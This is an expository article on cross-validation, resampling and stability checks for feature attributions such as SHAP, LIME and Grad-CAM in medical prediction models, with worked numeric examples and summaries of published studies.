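# Cross-Validation and Stability Checks for Feature Attributions in Medical AI

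## What feature attributions claim and what checking them means

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input, or feature, a score for its contribution to that output. In medicine the features may be laboratory values, vital signs, entries in a patient's record or regions of an X-ray, and the output is usually the probability of a diagnosis or of an outcome such as death. A local attribution covers one prediction for one patient, while a global attribution summarises many patients, most often by averaging the absolute values of their local scores. Researchers tend to publish global attributions as rankings. The procedure that computes the scores, called the explainer, is separate from the model, so one model can have several explanations.

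Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives one patient a high risk, and the report on the doctor's screen lists blood lactate as the main reason. Lactate often rises when tissues run short of oxygen, and in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* it ranked first for an ensemble of decision trees, ahead of a coma score and mean arterial pressure. "Lactate is the main reason" can be a claim about the model's calculation or about the patient's illness, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. A common check is to retrain the model on different patients and see whether lactate still ranks first, but this alone is not enough to settle either claim.

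### How the explainers compute their scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add when they join the team, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. In SHAP, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. The calculation starts from a base value, which is the prediction with no features known, and ends at the patient's actual prediction.

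For example, suppose a model uses two features, lactate and age. It predicts a risk of 0.10 when neither is known, 0.30 with lactate alone, 0.20 with age alone and 0.50 with both.

| Order of joining | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Age, then lactate | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Lactate gets 0.25 and age 0.15. Together they make 0.40, exactly the distance from 0.10 to 0.50. For any number of features the rule is

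$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a subset without feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee's name for the adding-up property is "local accuracy", which is easy to misread, because it holds for a bad model as well as for a good one. It also fixes only the total. A split of 0.20 and 0.20 would add up just as well, and it takes further conditions to single out the Shapley split. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

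*v(S)* is awkward to calculate because most models cannot make a prediction from lactate alone, so the explainer has to fill in the age. It can draw ages from all patients, whatever their lactate, which gives marginal Shapley values. Or it can draw them from patients with similar lactate, which gives conditional ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but several of their ways of computing it assume that the features are independent, which amounts to using the marginal version. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for both kinds, traces misleading marginal values partly to implausible inputs. When features depend strongly on each other, the explainer gives the model patients who could hardly exist, such as one with a very large waist and a very low body weight. The exact sum also takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have more than a million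 subsets. General-purpose explainers therefore sample some of the subsets, so a second run may produce a different ranking, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) point out in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to these weighted predictions, allowing only a handful of features to have nonzero coefficients, and uses those coefficients as the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get positive coefficients, and the absence of fatigue counts against the prediction. The linear model only has to match the original model near this one patient.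 The user chooses how near, and if the original model is strongly nonlinear even within that neighbourhood, no linear model will match it closely.

For images, the attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for making these maps for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how sensitive the score for the chosen diagnosis is to each grid (the gradient), averages that sensitivity over the grid to get a single weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks the paper describes. It marks a location but doesn't identify what the network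 responded to there. *Deep learning approach for early prediction of COVID-19 mortality using chest X-ray* is a typical medical example, applying Grad-CAM to the X-rays and SHAP to the patients' records.

### Stable, faithful, plausible, relevant

With the scores in hand, a reader of the lactate report could still be asking any of four things.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something is varied, so a claim of stability is meaningful only if it specifies what was varied. A check may rerun the explainer, slightly change the patient's values, or change the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training or in computing the explanation), the patients in the training set, or the explainer itself. All these checks compare explanations with other explanations, which makes them easier to run because nobody needs to know the correct one. However, an explainer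 with a systematic error can still score very well on them.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the behaviour of the model it explains. For example, if a high lactate value drives a patient's predicted risk, replacing it with a normal value should lower that risk considerably. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who consults an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons. Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, and established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

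Plausibility is agreement with what clinicians expect or mark. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and although their paper is about language processing, the distinction applies equally to medicine. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. If a doctor agrees with an explanation that lists lactate, this confirms that lactate matters in sepsis but doesn't show whether the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and that seems right for a hospital, where a reassuring list of reasons is likely to get less scrutiny than an odd one.

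A feature has disease relevance if it is related to the outcome in patients, whatever the model does with it. That relation can reflect hospital practice as well as the patient's biology. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test had been ordered was associated with survival three years later, regardless of the result. In 118 of the 174 tests where the two were compared, the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. A model may therefore get part of its information from a doctor being worried enough to order a lactate test, and the attribution score for "lactate" will not separate that information from the patient's lactate level.

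These questions can have different answers in a single example. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values for those four features and BMI. The marginal version gave BMI a value of zero. The conditional version gave it some credit because BMI is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features' shares shrank even though the model had not changed.

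The conditional score for BMI is unfaithful to what the model computes, because changing a person's BMI would not change the prediction. Yet few clinicians would object to seeing BMI on a list of reasons for a mortality risk, and BMI does carry information about mortality through its correlation with the other features. The score would probably be stable too. Chen and colleagues did not test that, but correlations estimated from 25,000 people should not change much from one sample to another. They conclude that neither marginal nor conditional values are wrong in general. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to know why a system produced its output, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit someone looking for biological relationships. This division is sensible as long as whoever publishes the scores states which kind they are.

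### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Many of the stability checks on medical models come from statistics, where they were developed to test predictions. A model nearly always does better on the patients it was fitted to than on new ones, because fitting picks up chance patterns in the sample along with real ones. Researchers who have only one dataset need a way to estimate this difference.

In *k*-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into *k* roughly equal groups, called folds. With 1,000 patients and five folds, each fold holds 200. The researchers train a model on four folds and test it on the fifth, repeat this with a new model until each fold has been the test set once, and average the five results. Each patient gets a prediction from a model that never saw that patient in training. Nested cross-validation adds a second loop inside each training set to choose the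 model's settings, so that the data used to test the final result play no part in that choice. *Predicting Intraocular Pressure From Glaucoma Patients Receiving Medication Treatment* used nested cross-validation to pick the best of several algorithms, on the grounds that a single split into training and test patients overestimates performance when data are scarce.

The bootstrap creates new datasets of the same size as the original by sampling patients at random with replacement. In 1,000 draws from 1,000 patients, some patients are drawn more than once and, on average, about 368 are not drawn at all. One fits a model to each of several hundred such datasets, and the spread of the results indicates how much they depend on which patients were in the sample. The review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* recommends the bootstrap in particular because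 it can cover every step of building a model, including variable selection. The review found internal validation in only 16 of 34 articles, and 11 of those 16 had used the weaker method of splitting the data once.

*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* notes that internal validation tests the process of fitting a model, not the model itself. This matters for explanations because five-fold cross-validation produces five models, while the hospital will normally run a sixth, fitted to all the patients in the dataset.

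### Two meanings of "cross-validating" an explanation

Researchers can run the explainer on the model from each refit and compare the rankings. This is the first thing "cross-validation" can mean for explanations. *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers* did this with 15 refits. It computed SHAP values only for the patients left out of training in each refit (out-of-fold attributions), then averaged each feature's importance over the refits and gave a confidence interval. *Similarity Gait Networks with XAI for Parkinson’s Disease Classification* used 30 refits, kept the shortest list of features that covered 95% of the total SHAP importance, and calculated the percentage of refits in which each feature recurred.

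The other meaning is comparing different explainers on the same fitted model. Shi, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality*, trained one model and checked its SHAP scores against its LIME scores. The first procedure instead refits the model and keeps the explainer fixed, which makes a shift in the ranking hard to interpret. Two models fitted to different patients may rely on different features. If they do, two different rankings can both be faithful, and an explainer that returned the same ranking for both models would be wrong.

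### Why accuracy is no evidence about the explanation

Cross-validation measures how well a model predicts, so a good result does not show that the model's feature attributions are correct. The accuracy calculation uses only the predictions and the outcomes, so replacing every SHAP value in a study with a random number would leave the cross-validated accuracy unchanged.

Models can make the same predictions in different ways. Suppose a dataset contains the same blood pressure reading in two columns. A linear model can put all its weight on the first column, all on the second, or half on each. The predictions for every patient in the dataset are the same in each case, and so is the accuracy, but the faithful attributions differ. Real features are seldom exact copies, but strong correlation between features, called collinearity, has much the same effect. Attributions can also differ between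 types of model. In *Development and external validation of an artificial intelligence model for predicting mortality*, SHAP ranked emergency surgery, temperature and pulse rate highest for one tree-based model of patients in intensive care after surgery, while age was among the leading features for two others. Lactate was a significant contributor in all three.

A model can be highly accurate for reasons that nobody would accept. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a piece of the message header that appeared in 22% of the training texts, 99% of them from the atheism group. They also cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and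 validation data. Refitting the model would do little to reveal such a fault, because every fold contains the same leak and the identification number would probably rank near the top each time. A faithful explanation would expose it to anyone who knew that an identification number should not predict a disease.

Accuracy is indirectly related to disease relevance. If a model predicts no better than chance on new patients, it has learnt little about them, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model will contain little information about the disease.

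## Repeating an explanation while the model stays fixed

The stability checks that need the least computation keep the fitted model unchanged. A researcher either reruns the explainer on the same patient or slightly changes the patient's values and explains the new prediction. In a rerun, the model and the patient's values are the same, so any difference between the two explanations comes from the explainer.

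### Why a second run gives different scores

The exact Shapley value involves no chance, but an estimate from sampled subsets does. The simplest sampling method, which *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes, puts the features in a random order, adds them one at a time and records how far the prediction moves when feature *i* joins. After *n* random orders it takes the average:

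$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\bigl[v(S_m\cup\{i\})-v(S_m)\bigr]$$

Here *S_m* is the set of features that came before *i* in the *m*-th order. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the exact Shapley value, but a single run will still differ from it. If the individual contributions are independent and have standard deviation σ, the average of *n* of them has variance σ²/*n*, so the typical error is σ/√*n*. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

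In the earlier example with two features, lactate adds 0.20 to the risk in one order and 0.30 in the other. An explainer that sampled a single order would score lactate and age at 0.20 each, or lactate at 0.30 and age at 0.10. With 25 sampled orders, the typical error in lactate's score falls to 0.01.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose explainer that Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates all the scores at once by sampling subsets of features, computing the prediction for each subset and fitting a weighted linear regression to the results. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients would equal the exact Shapley values if every subset were included. The regression also forces the scores to add up to the right total on every run, even when the individual scores are inaccurate. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran the method 250 times on one prediction from census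 data and found that almost all of its error was random variation rather than bias. They also derived a modified version whose variance provably shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and showed how to estimate the uncertainty of the scores, which the original method did not report.

LIME also generates its altered copies of the patient's data at random. Because it keeps only a few features, a small change in the copies can swap one feature for another. *S-LIME* (2021) illustrates this with a random forest of 500 trees fitted to breast cancer data. Repeated runs on one case selected different features, and even the top three changed order. More copies would help, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough.

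One can also remove the random step. *DLIME* (2019) groups the training patients into clusters and fits the linear model to the cluster closest to the patient being explained. On three healthcare datasets, it gave the same explanation in each of ten runs, while LIME's explanations varied. However, the quality of the local fit then depends on the clusters, which may be poor if the dataset is small. Grad-CAM has no random step, so rerunning it on the same network and image provides no new information about it.

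### Testing whether a ranking is settled

Most readers look at the order of the features and ignore the exact scores. Goldwasser and Hooker devised tests of how far down the list that order can be trusted. They assume that each score is drawn from a normal distribution centred on the exact value, that the draws for different features are independent, and that their variances are known. With enough samples, the normal distribution is a reasonable assumption, and the spread of the individual contributions gives a good estimate of the variance. The draws are independent when each feature gets its own random subsets, but only roughly independent for KernelSHAP, because all the scores come from one regression.

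The test of order begins with the feature that has the highest observed score. Its null hypothesis is that some other feature has a higher exact score. An ordinary significance test would be too lenient because the top feature ranked first partly through luck. The test therefore compares the top feature with each other feature, computes a *p*-value conditional on the top feature having ranked first, and keeps the largest of these *p*-values. If it is no greater than the chosen error rate α, the first rank passes, and the second feature goes through the same test against all the features below it. The procedure stops at the first failure. If *K* ranks have passed by then, the probability of any mistake in their order is at most α.

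When the runner-up produces the largest *p*-value, the comparison comes down to a familiar formula. The higher feature passes if

$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2/n_i+\sigma_j^2/n_j}}>z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where the threshold on the right is 1.96 for α = 0.05. Suppose that one run gives lactate a score of 0.12, age 0.09, pulse rate 0.08 and every other feature 0.03 or less, and that each score has a standard error of 0.008. The standard error of a difference is then about 0.011. Lactate leads age by 2.7 standard errors and passes. Age leads pulse rate by only 0.9, so the procedure stops with *K* = 1.

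A second test treats the top *K* features as a set, with *K* chosen beforehand, and requires only that each one rank above every feature outside the set. In the example, pulse rate is 4.4 standard errors above the highest-ranked feature outside the set. The hospital could report that lactate, age and pulse rate are the model's three main features and that lactate comes first, but it should not rank age and pulse rate against each other.

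If those scores came from 100 samples each, separating age from pulse rate would take about 490 samples per feature, assuming the gap stayed at 0.01. Adding samples and retesting until the result is significant isn't valid, because every extra test is another chance for a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest either discarding the samples for the undecided pair and drawing a larger fresh batch, or using a stricter test that remains valid under continuous checking.

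They tried the tests on neural networks fitted to five datasets, two of them on breast cancer. They picked 30 cases from each dataset, ran both Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP 50 times per case, and treated the most common ranking as the truth. The error rates stayed within the guaranteed limits, with worst-case rates of 4% at α = 0.05 and 12% at α = 0.2. But the tests often verified few ranks. On a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the median case had one verified rank at the stricter levels, and for over a quarter of cases the tests could not verify even the top feature at α = 0.05. The version that draws fresh batches did much better and could verify the order of the top five features on all five datasets, which suggests that the amount of sampling noise depends mostly on computing time.

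The tests verify the ranking that the explainer would produce with unlimited samples. That ranking is correct for the quantity the explainer estimates, which depends on the model, the data used to fill in missing features and the choice between marginal and conditional values. With enough samples, Chen and colleagues' marginal and conditional rankings could both pass, although they disagree about BMI. A clinician cannot use either ranking to determine whether losing weight would lower a patient's risk, however many samples the explainer uses.

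In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run the explainer 50 times on each case, estimate the distribution of every feature's score, and count how many of the top features have distributions that hardly overlap. For a random forest on a heart disease dataset, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's in 74% of cases, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's in 36%, with ties included in both figures. On a diabetes dataset, SHAP's scores barely varied, which gave it the maximum separation between neighbouring features. Conti et al. prove that an explainer whose scores converge on the true ones must reach this maximum. However, reaching it doesn't show that the scores are correct, because an explainer that returned the same wrong scores every time would reach it too, as long as each feature's score was different.

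### The choice of background data

SHAP fills in missing values from a set of patients called the background data, and the model's average prediction for these patients is the base value. SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 randomly chosen rows of the training data, and a different 100 rows will give somewhat different scores.

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how background size affects the stability of SHAP values for a neural network that predicted death in hospital. The data were 44,918 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. For each of several background sizes, they drew 100 random background sets and used each set to explain the same 13,476 admissions. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending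 on the variable. The square-root rule predicts a factor of ten.

The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Average agreement rose from 0.868 to 0.924. A stricter score, which measures whether neighbouring features keep their exact order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644 out of a possible 1. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle ones, so these results better support a claim that lactate is among a model's leading features than a claim that it ranks eighth and creatinine ninth.

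The composition of the background matters as well as its size. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, used the same database, in which only 8.8% of patients died. They compared a background with that death rate to one in which half the patients had died. The ranking of variables changed, although those at the very top and bottom mostly kept their places. Several anomalous points also disappeared with the balanced background, such as one for a patient whose age had an effect out of line with the general trend. Liu and colleagues regard most of these points as artefacts of imbalance and recommend the balanced background. As support, they show that the variables ranked highest after balancing made better predictors in new models.

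That last result is evidence about which variables carry information on mortality, but it doesn't show that the new scores describe the original model more faithfully. Changing the background also changes what the scores measure. If a patient's predicted risk is 0.50 and the base value is 0.10, the scores must sum to 0.40. If a background with more deaths raises the base value to 0.45, they must sum to 0.05, and a feature that had a positive score may now have a negative one. This difference between the two sets of scores isn't noise, so a paper that reports SHAP values without describing the background leaves out part of their definition.

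### Separating the explainer's share from the model's

All of this variation occurs with one fixed model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared it with variation from training in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They held the explainer's seed constant and retrained the model with different seeds, then kept one trained model and changed the explainer's seed, which selects the background rows. Each setting had five runs with 100 background rows.

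On the two smaller datasets, one of 392 women in a diabetes study and the other of 988 loan applicants, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two larger datasets, each with about 45,000 people, rerunning the explainer changed them more. Hwang and colleagues find this consistent with models varying more when trained on less data. Four datasets are not many, but if the pattern holds, researchers with a few hundred patients could rerun their explainer, see little change and miss the greater instability caused by retraining.

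The explainer still accounted for a considerable share of the instability. For a transformer (a type of neural network, here adapted to tables) on the diabetes data, the three most important features differed between two runs in 30% of comparisons. For 11% of the women, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. These differences almost disappeared when the background included all 313 training patients. The model had only eight features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate all 256 subsets, and using the full background left no random sampling. This may also explain why SHAP looked almost perfectly stable on diabetes data in the experiments of Conti and colleagues, who seem to have kept the same background throughout. On a dataset of heart rhythm disorders with 278 features, where evaluating every subset is impossible, the top feature changed between runs for more than half of the patients.

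How stable an explanation looks depends heavily on the measure used. Hwang and colleagues also computed the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, and by this measure nearly every explanation looked stable. The ranking can still change, because a tiny shift can reorder features with similar scores. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable ranking either.

Two causes of the explainer's variation remain mixed: the choice of background rows and KernelSHAP's random sampling of subsets. The seed controlled the first but not the second, so Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all of the explainer's share to the background.

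They also tested a popular way of getting steadier results, which replaces random background rows with cluster centres. Reruns then agreed closely. But on a credit-scoring dataset of 45,000 people, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training background in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For a decision tree, the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for ordinary random rows. Anyone judging by reruns alone would have preferred the cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues note that cluster centres define a different background and so a different target, which means the gap isn't simply an error. But a user who wanted scores relative to the actual patients would not get them.

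### Disturbing the patient's values

Two blood samples from the same patient rarely give exactly the same lactate level, and one would expect roughly the same explanation for both. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, set out a standard way to measure this. It divides the change in the attributions by the change in the input and takes the worst case within a small neighbourhood:

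$$\text{sensitivity}(x)=\max_{0<\|\delta\|\le r}\frac{\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Here *x* is the patient, Φ(*x*) is the list of attributions, δ is the disturbance and *r* is the largest disturbance allowed. Suppose lactate rises by 0.1 on a standardised scale, its attribution goes from 0.25 to 0.28, and the attribution for age goes from 0.15 to 0.11. The attributions moved by √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the ratio is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Features need a common scale, or a change of one unit in platelet count would count as much as one unit of lactate. In practice researchers try many random disturbances and keep the largest ratio, which can miss the true worst case.

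Medical studies more often report how much the list of top features changes. A preprint from August 2026 tested SHAP this way on data from 1,100 patients with various cancers, adding random noise and leaving out features. The Jaccard index averaged 0.778 across noise levels, about the score for two lists of eight features that share seven. The Spearman correlation, which compares whole rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, averaged 0.858. The preprint presents the repeated appearance of one gene, SPRR1B, as confirmation that the model captures real biological signals.

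Those figures support a narrower conclusion, that SHAP's explanations of this model change only moderately when the data get worse. A gene could keep its place because it matters in cancer or because it tracks something incidental, such as which hospital supplied the sample, and adding noise would not distinguish these cases. When features are left out, part of the measured instability may be appropriate, because if lactate is missing from a patient's record, a faithful explanation cannot attribute any of the prediction to that patient's lactate level.

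### When an attribution ought to change

A program that printed "lactate, age, pulse rate" for every patient would have a sensitivity of zero, the lowest possible, and a perfect Jaccard index and Spearman correlation under any amount of noise. Yeh and colleagues call such an unchanging explanation vacuous.

But an accurate explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. Suppose a decision tree assigns a risk of 0.10 when lactate is below 2.0 and 0.40 when it is above. Two patients with levels of 1.99 and 2.01 are nearly identical, but lactate raises the risk of only the second. Their faithful attributions therefore differ greatly, and dividing that difference by the tiny change in input gives a very high sensitivity. Any fault lies in the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the trade-off between faithfulness and stability as inevitable, and *Reliable Explanations or Random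 Noise?* (2026) argues that any explanation that tracks a model with such jumps must also jump. For smoother models the conflict may be slight. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs, within limits, made it both less sensitive and closer to the model's behaviour.

One response, proposed in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), is to divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation of the patient, or in its output, instead of by the change in the input. In the decision tree example, the large shift in lactate's score would then count for less, because the output shifted too. The fixed list of three features would still score perfectly, though, because the list never changes and the ratio is therefore zero.

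Catching that kind of failure requires a test in which the prediction changes and the explanation should change with it. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues ran such a test on seven methods of making saliency maps, including Grad-CAM. They trained networks on a collection of 191,229 chest X-rays and searched for tiny pixel changes that would reverse the network's finding but leave the map the same. In one image, the predicted probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the highlighted regions barely changed. Over the whole test set, the networks' AUC (the chance that they rank a patient with the finding above one without it) fell from 0.88 to 0.01 on the altered images.

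Zhang and colleagues then did the reverse. They kept the predictions constant and moved the highlighted area towards the top right corner of the image. Two radiologists were shown 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays. One picked out the altered X-ray in 63 pairs and the other in 121, whereas guessing would have given about 135.

An optimisation procedure searched for these alterations, so the results show that a map or a prediction can change without the other, but not how often this happens with ordinary variation between scans. The same limit applies to the low correlations that Zhang and colleagues report between changes in prediction and changes in map (at most 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second), because the images were built to break that link. Some of the effect carried over to a commercial prototype whose workings the researchers could not see. X-rays altered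 to fool the researchers' own networks lowered the prototype's AUC by 8.6% but hardly changed its saliency maps.

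## How to refit a model and compare its explanations

If a hospital had collected its data a year later, it would have trained its sepsis model on different patients, and lactate might not have ranked as the most important feature. Refitting checks estimate how much an explanation depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. Before SHAP existed, Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006) had already studied how much an algorithm's preferred features change between training sets drawn from the same source, in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*. Researchers seldom have several such sets, so they resample the one they have, and the same level of agreement can mean quite different things depending on how they resample.

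### The procedure

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, describe a fairly complete version for 88 patients recovering from hip-fracture surgery. They used five folds and repeated the whole division ten times, which gave 50 refits of each model. With a tuning step added, the procedure is:

1. Divide the patients into folds, keeping all of a patient's records in the same fold.
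2. Set one fold aside. Using only the other folds, fill in missing values, rescale and select features, and tune the model's settings.
3. Train the model on those same patients.
4. Run the explainer on the patients in the fold that was set aside, and save each patient's scores.
5. Repeat until every fold has been set aside once, then start again with a new random division.
6. Turn each model's scores into a ranking and compare the rankings.

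How the data are split matters when patients contribute more than one record. If the same person has records in both the training and the validation set, a model can score well by recognising individuals. Features that identify people would then rank high, probably in every refit. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* had several recordings per person and split the data by person, so that nobody had recordings in both sets.

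Agreement is easiest to inflate by accident in step 2. Suppose researchers start with 5,000 genes, keep the 20 that correlate best with the outcome in the whole dataset, and only then divide the patients into folds. Every refit chooses from the same 20 genes, so the rankings will overlap heavily, mostly because the researchers didn't repeat the gene selection for each refit. The selection also used data from the held-out patients, so they no longer provide a fair test.

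Less drastic steps also belong inside the folds. Chen, Huang and colleagues replaced missing values with the median of the training folds alone, and *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers* repeated both scaling and tuning in each of its 15 refits. Tuning directly affects explanations in a model such as the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. The size of the penalty determines how many features get a nonzero score, so fixing it in advance removes one source of variation. Chen, Huang and colleagues fixed their models' settings to avoid overfitting, which is reasonable with 88 patients, but their stability figures therefore describe a procedure without tuning.

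Step 4 produces out-of-fold attributions. A model's predictions for its training patients partly reflect chance patterns it has memorised, so a faithful explanation of those predictions will include the features it used to memorise them. Scheda and Diciotti (2022), in *Explanations of Machine Learning Models in Repeated Nested Cross-Validation*, therefore calculated SHAP values separately for the training and test sets. They predicted the ages of 159 healthy people from brain scans, using five folds and 100 repeats. In one task, the training and test sets gave identical feature rankings. In the other two, the rankings matched only for the first three features in one task and the first four in the other.

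The order of averaging in step 6 can change the result. Suppose lactate raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.10 in half of the models and lowers it by 0.10 in the other half. The signed scores average to zero, which makes lactate look irrelevant even though every model used it. Taking absolute values within each model first gives an average of 0.10. Chen, Huang and colleagues averaged the signed scores for each patient to make their main plots, but used the separate folds to measure stability. For each feature, they reported its mean rank, the standard deviation of its rank, and how often it reached the top five. These measures can't be calculated from the averaged scores alone.

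### What to vary and which patients to explain

A refit can change the random seed, the training patients or both. Changing only the seed shows how much the ranking depends on arbitrary choices during training, such as a neural network's starting weights, but not how it would change with other patients. This test is uninformative for ordinary logistic regression, which has no random step and should reach the same coefficients every time. To separate the effects of the seed and the patients, a researcher could draw ten resampled datasets and train on each with five seeds. If the rankings differ as much between seeds as between datasets, most of the instability comes from the training algorithm.

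The explainer should stay as constant as possible across refits. If each refit takes its SHAP background from its own training folds, the reference point changes along with the model. Using the same background for every refit avoids this, and using enough samples per explanation keeps the explainer's noise small.

In ordinary cross-validation, each model's attributions come from a different group of patients. With 88 patients and five folds, a group has only 17 or 18 members. If lactate ranks lower in the third fold, the model may rely on it less, or that fold may contain few patients with high lactate. One remedy is to keep a group of patients out of every training set and compute every model's attributions on that group. Any difference then comes from the models, but fewer patients remain for training. Researchers who can't spare them can repeat the whole cross-validation and compare the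 feature rankings from each repeat, because each repeat gives every patient one out-of-fold score per feature. However, each of these rankings pools several models, and averaging over refitted models tends to hide how much single models differ.

### The model that the hospital uses

A hospital would deploy a model trained on all 88 patients, not one of these 50. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) examines the corresponding problem for prediction error. It proves that, for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, cross-validation is better seen as estimating the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population than the error of the model just fitted, which is what most people want. Under standard assumptions about the noise, once the patients' features are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true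 error.

The theorem doesn't cover attributions, but similar caution seems sensible. Lactate could rank first in 45 of 50 refits but fourth in the deployed model, which is the one the doctor would see. The obvious precaution is to explain the deployed model too and report how its ranking compares with those from the refits.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Suppose two refits rank five features as follows.

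| Feature | Rank in model A | Rank in model B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pulse rate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Platelet count | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For rankings without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of features and *d_i* is the difference between the two ranks of feature *i*. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Most readers would take that as good agreement, yet the two models disagree about the most important feature. Spearman's formula also gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as a swap at the bottom. If lactate and age had kept their places and only the last two features had traded, ρ would be 0.9, and it would be 0.9 again if only the first two had traded.

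Kendall's τ compares the order of each pair of features in two rankings. Five features make ten pairs, and models A and B put eight of them in the same order and two in opposite orders, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. This is lower than Spearman's ρ because the two measures have different scales, so a study that reports τ = 0.6 may have rankings as stable as one that reports ρ = 0.8.

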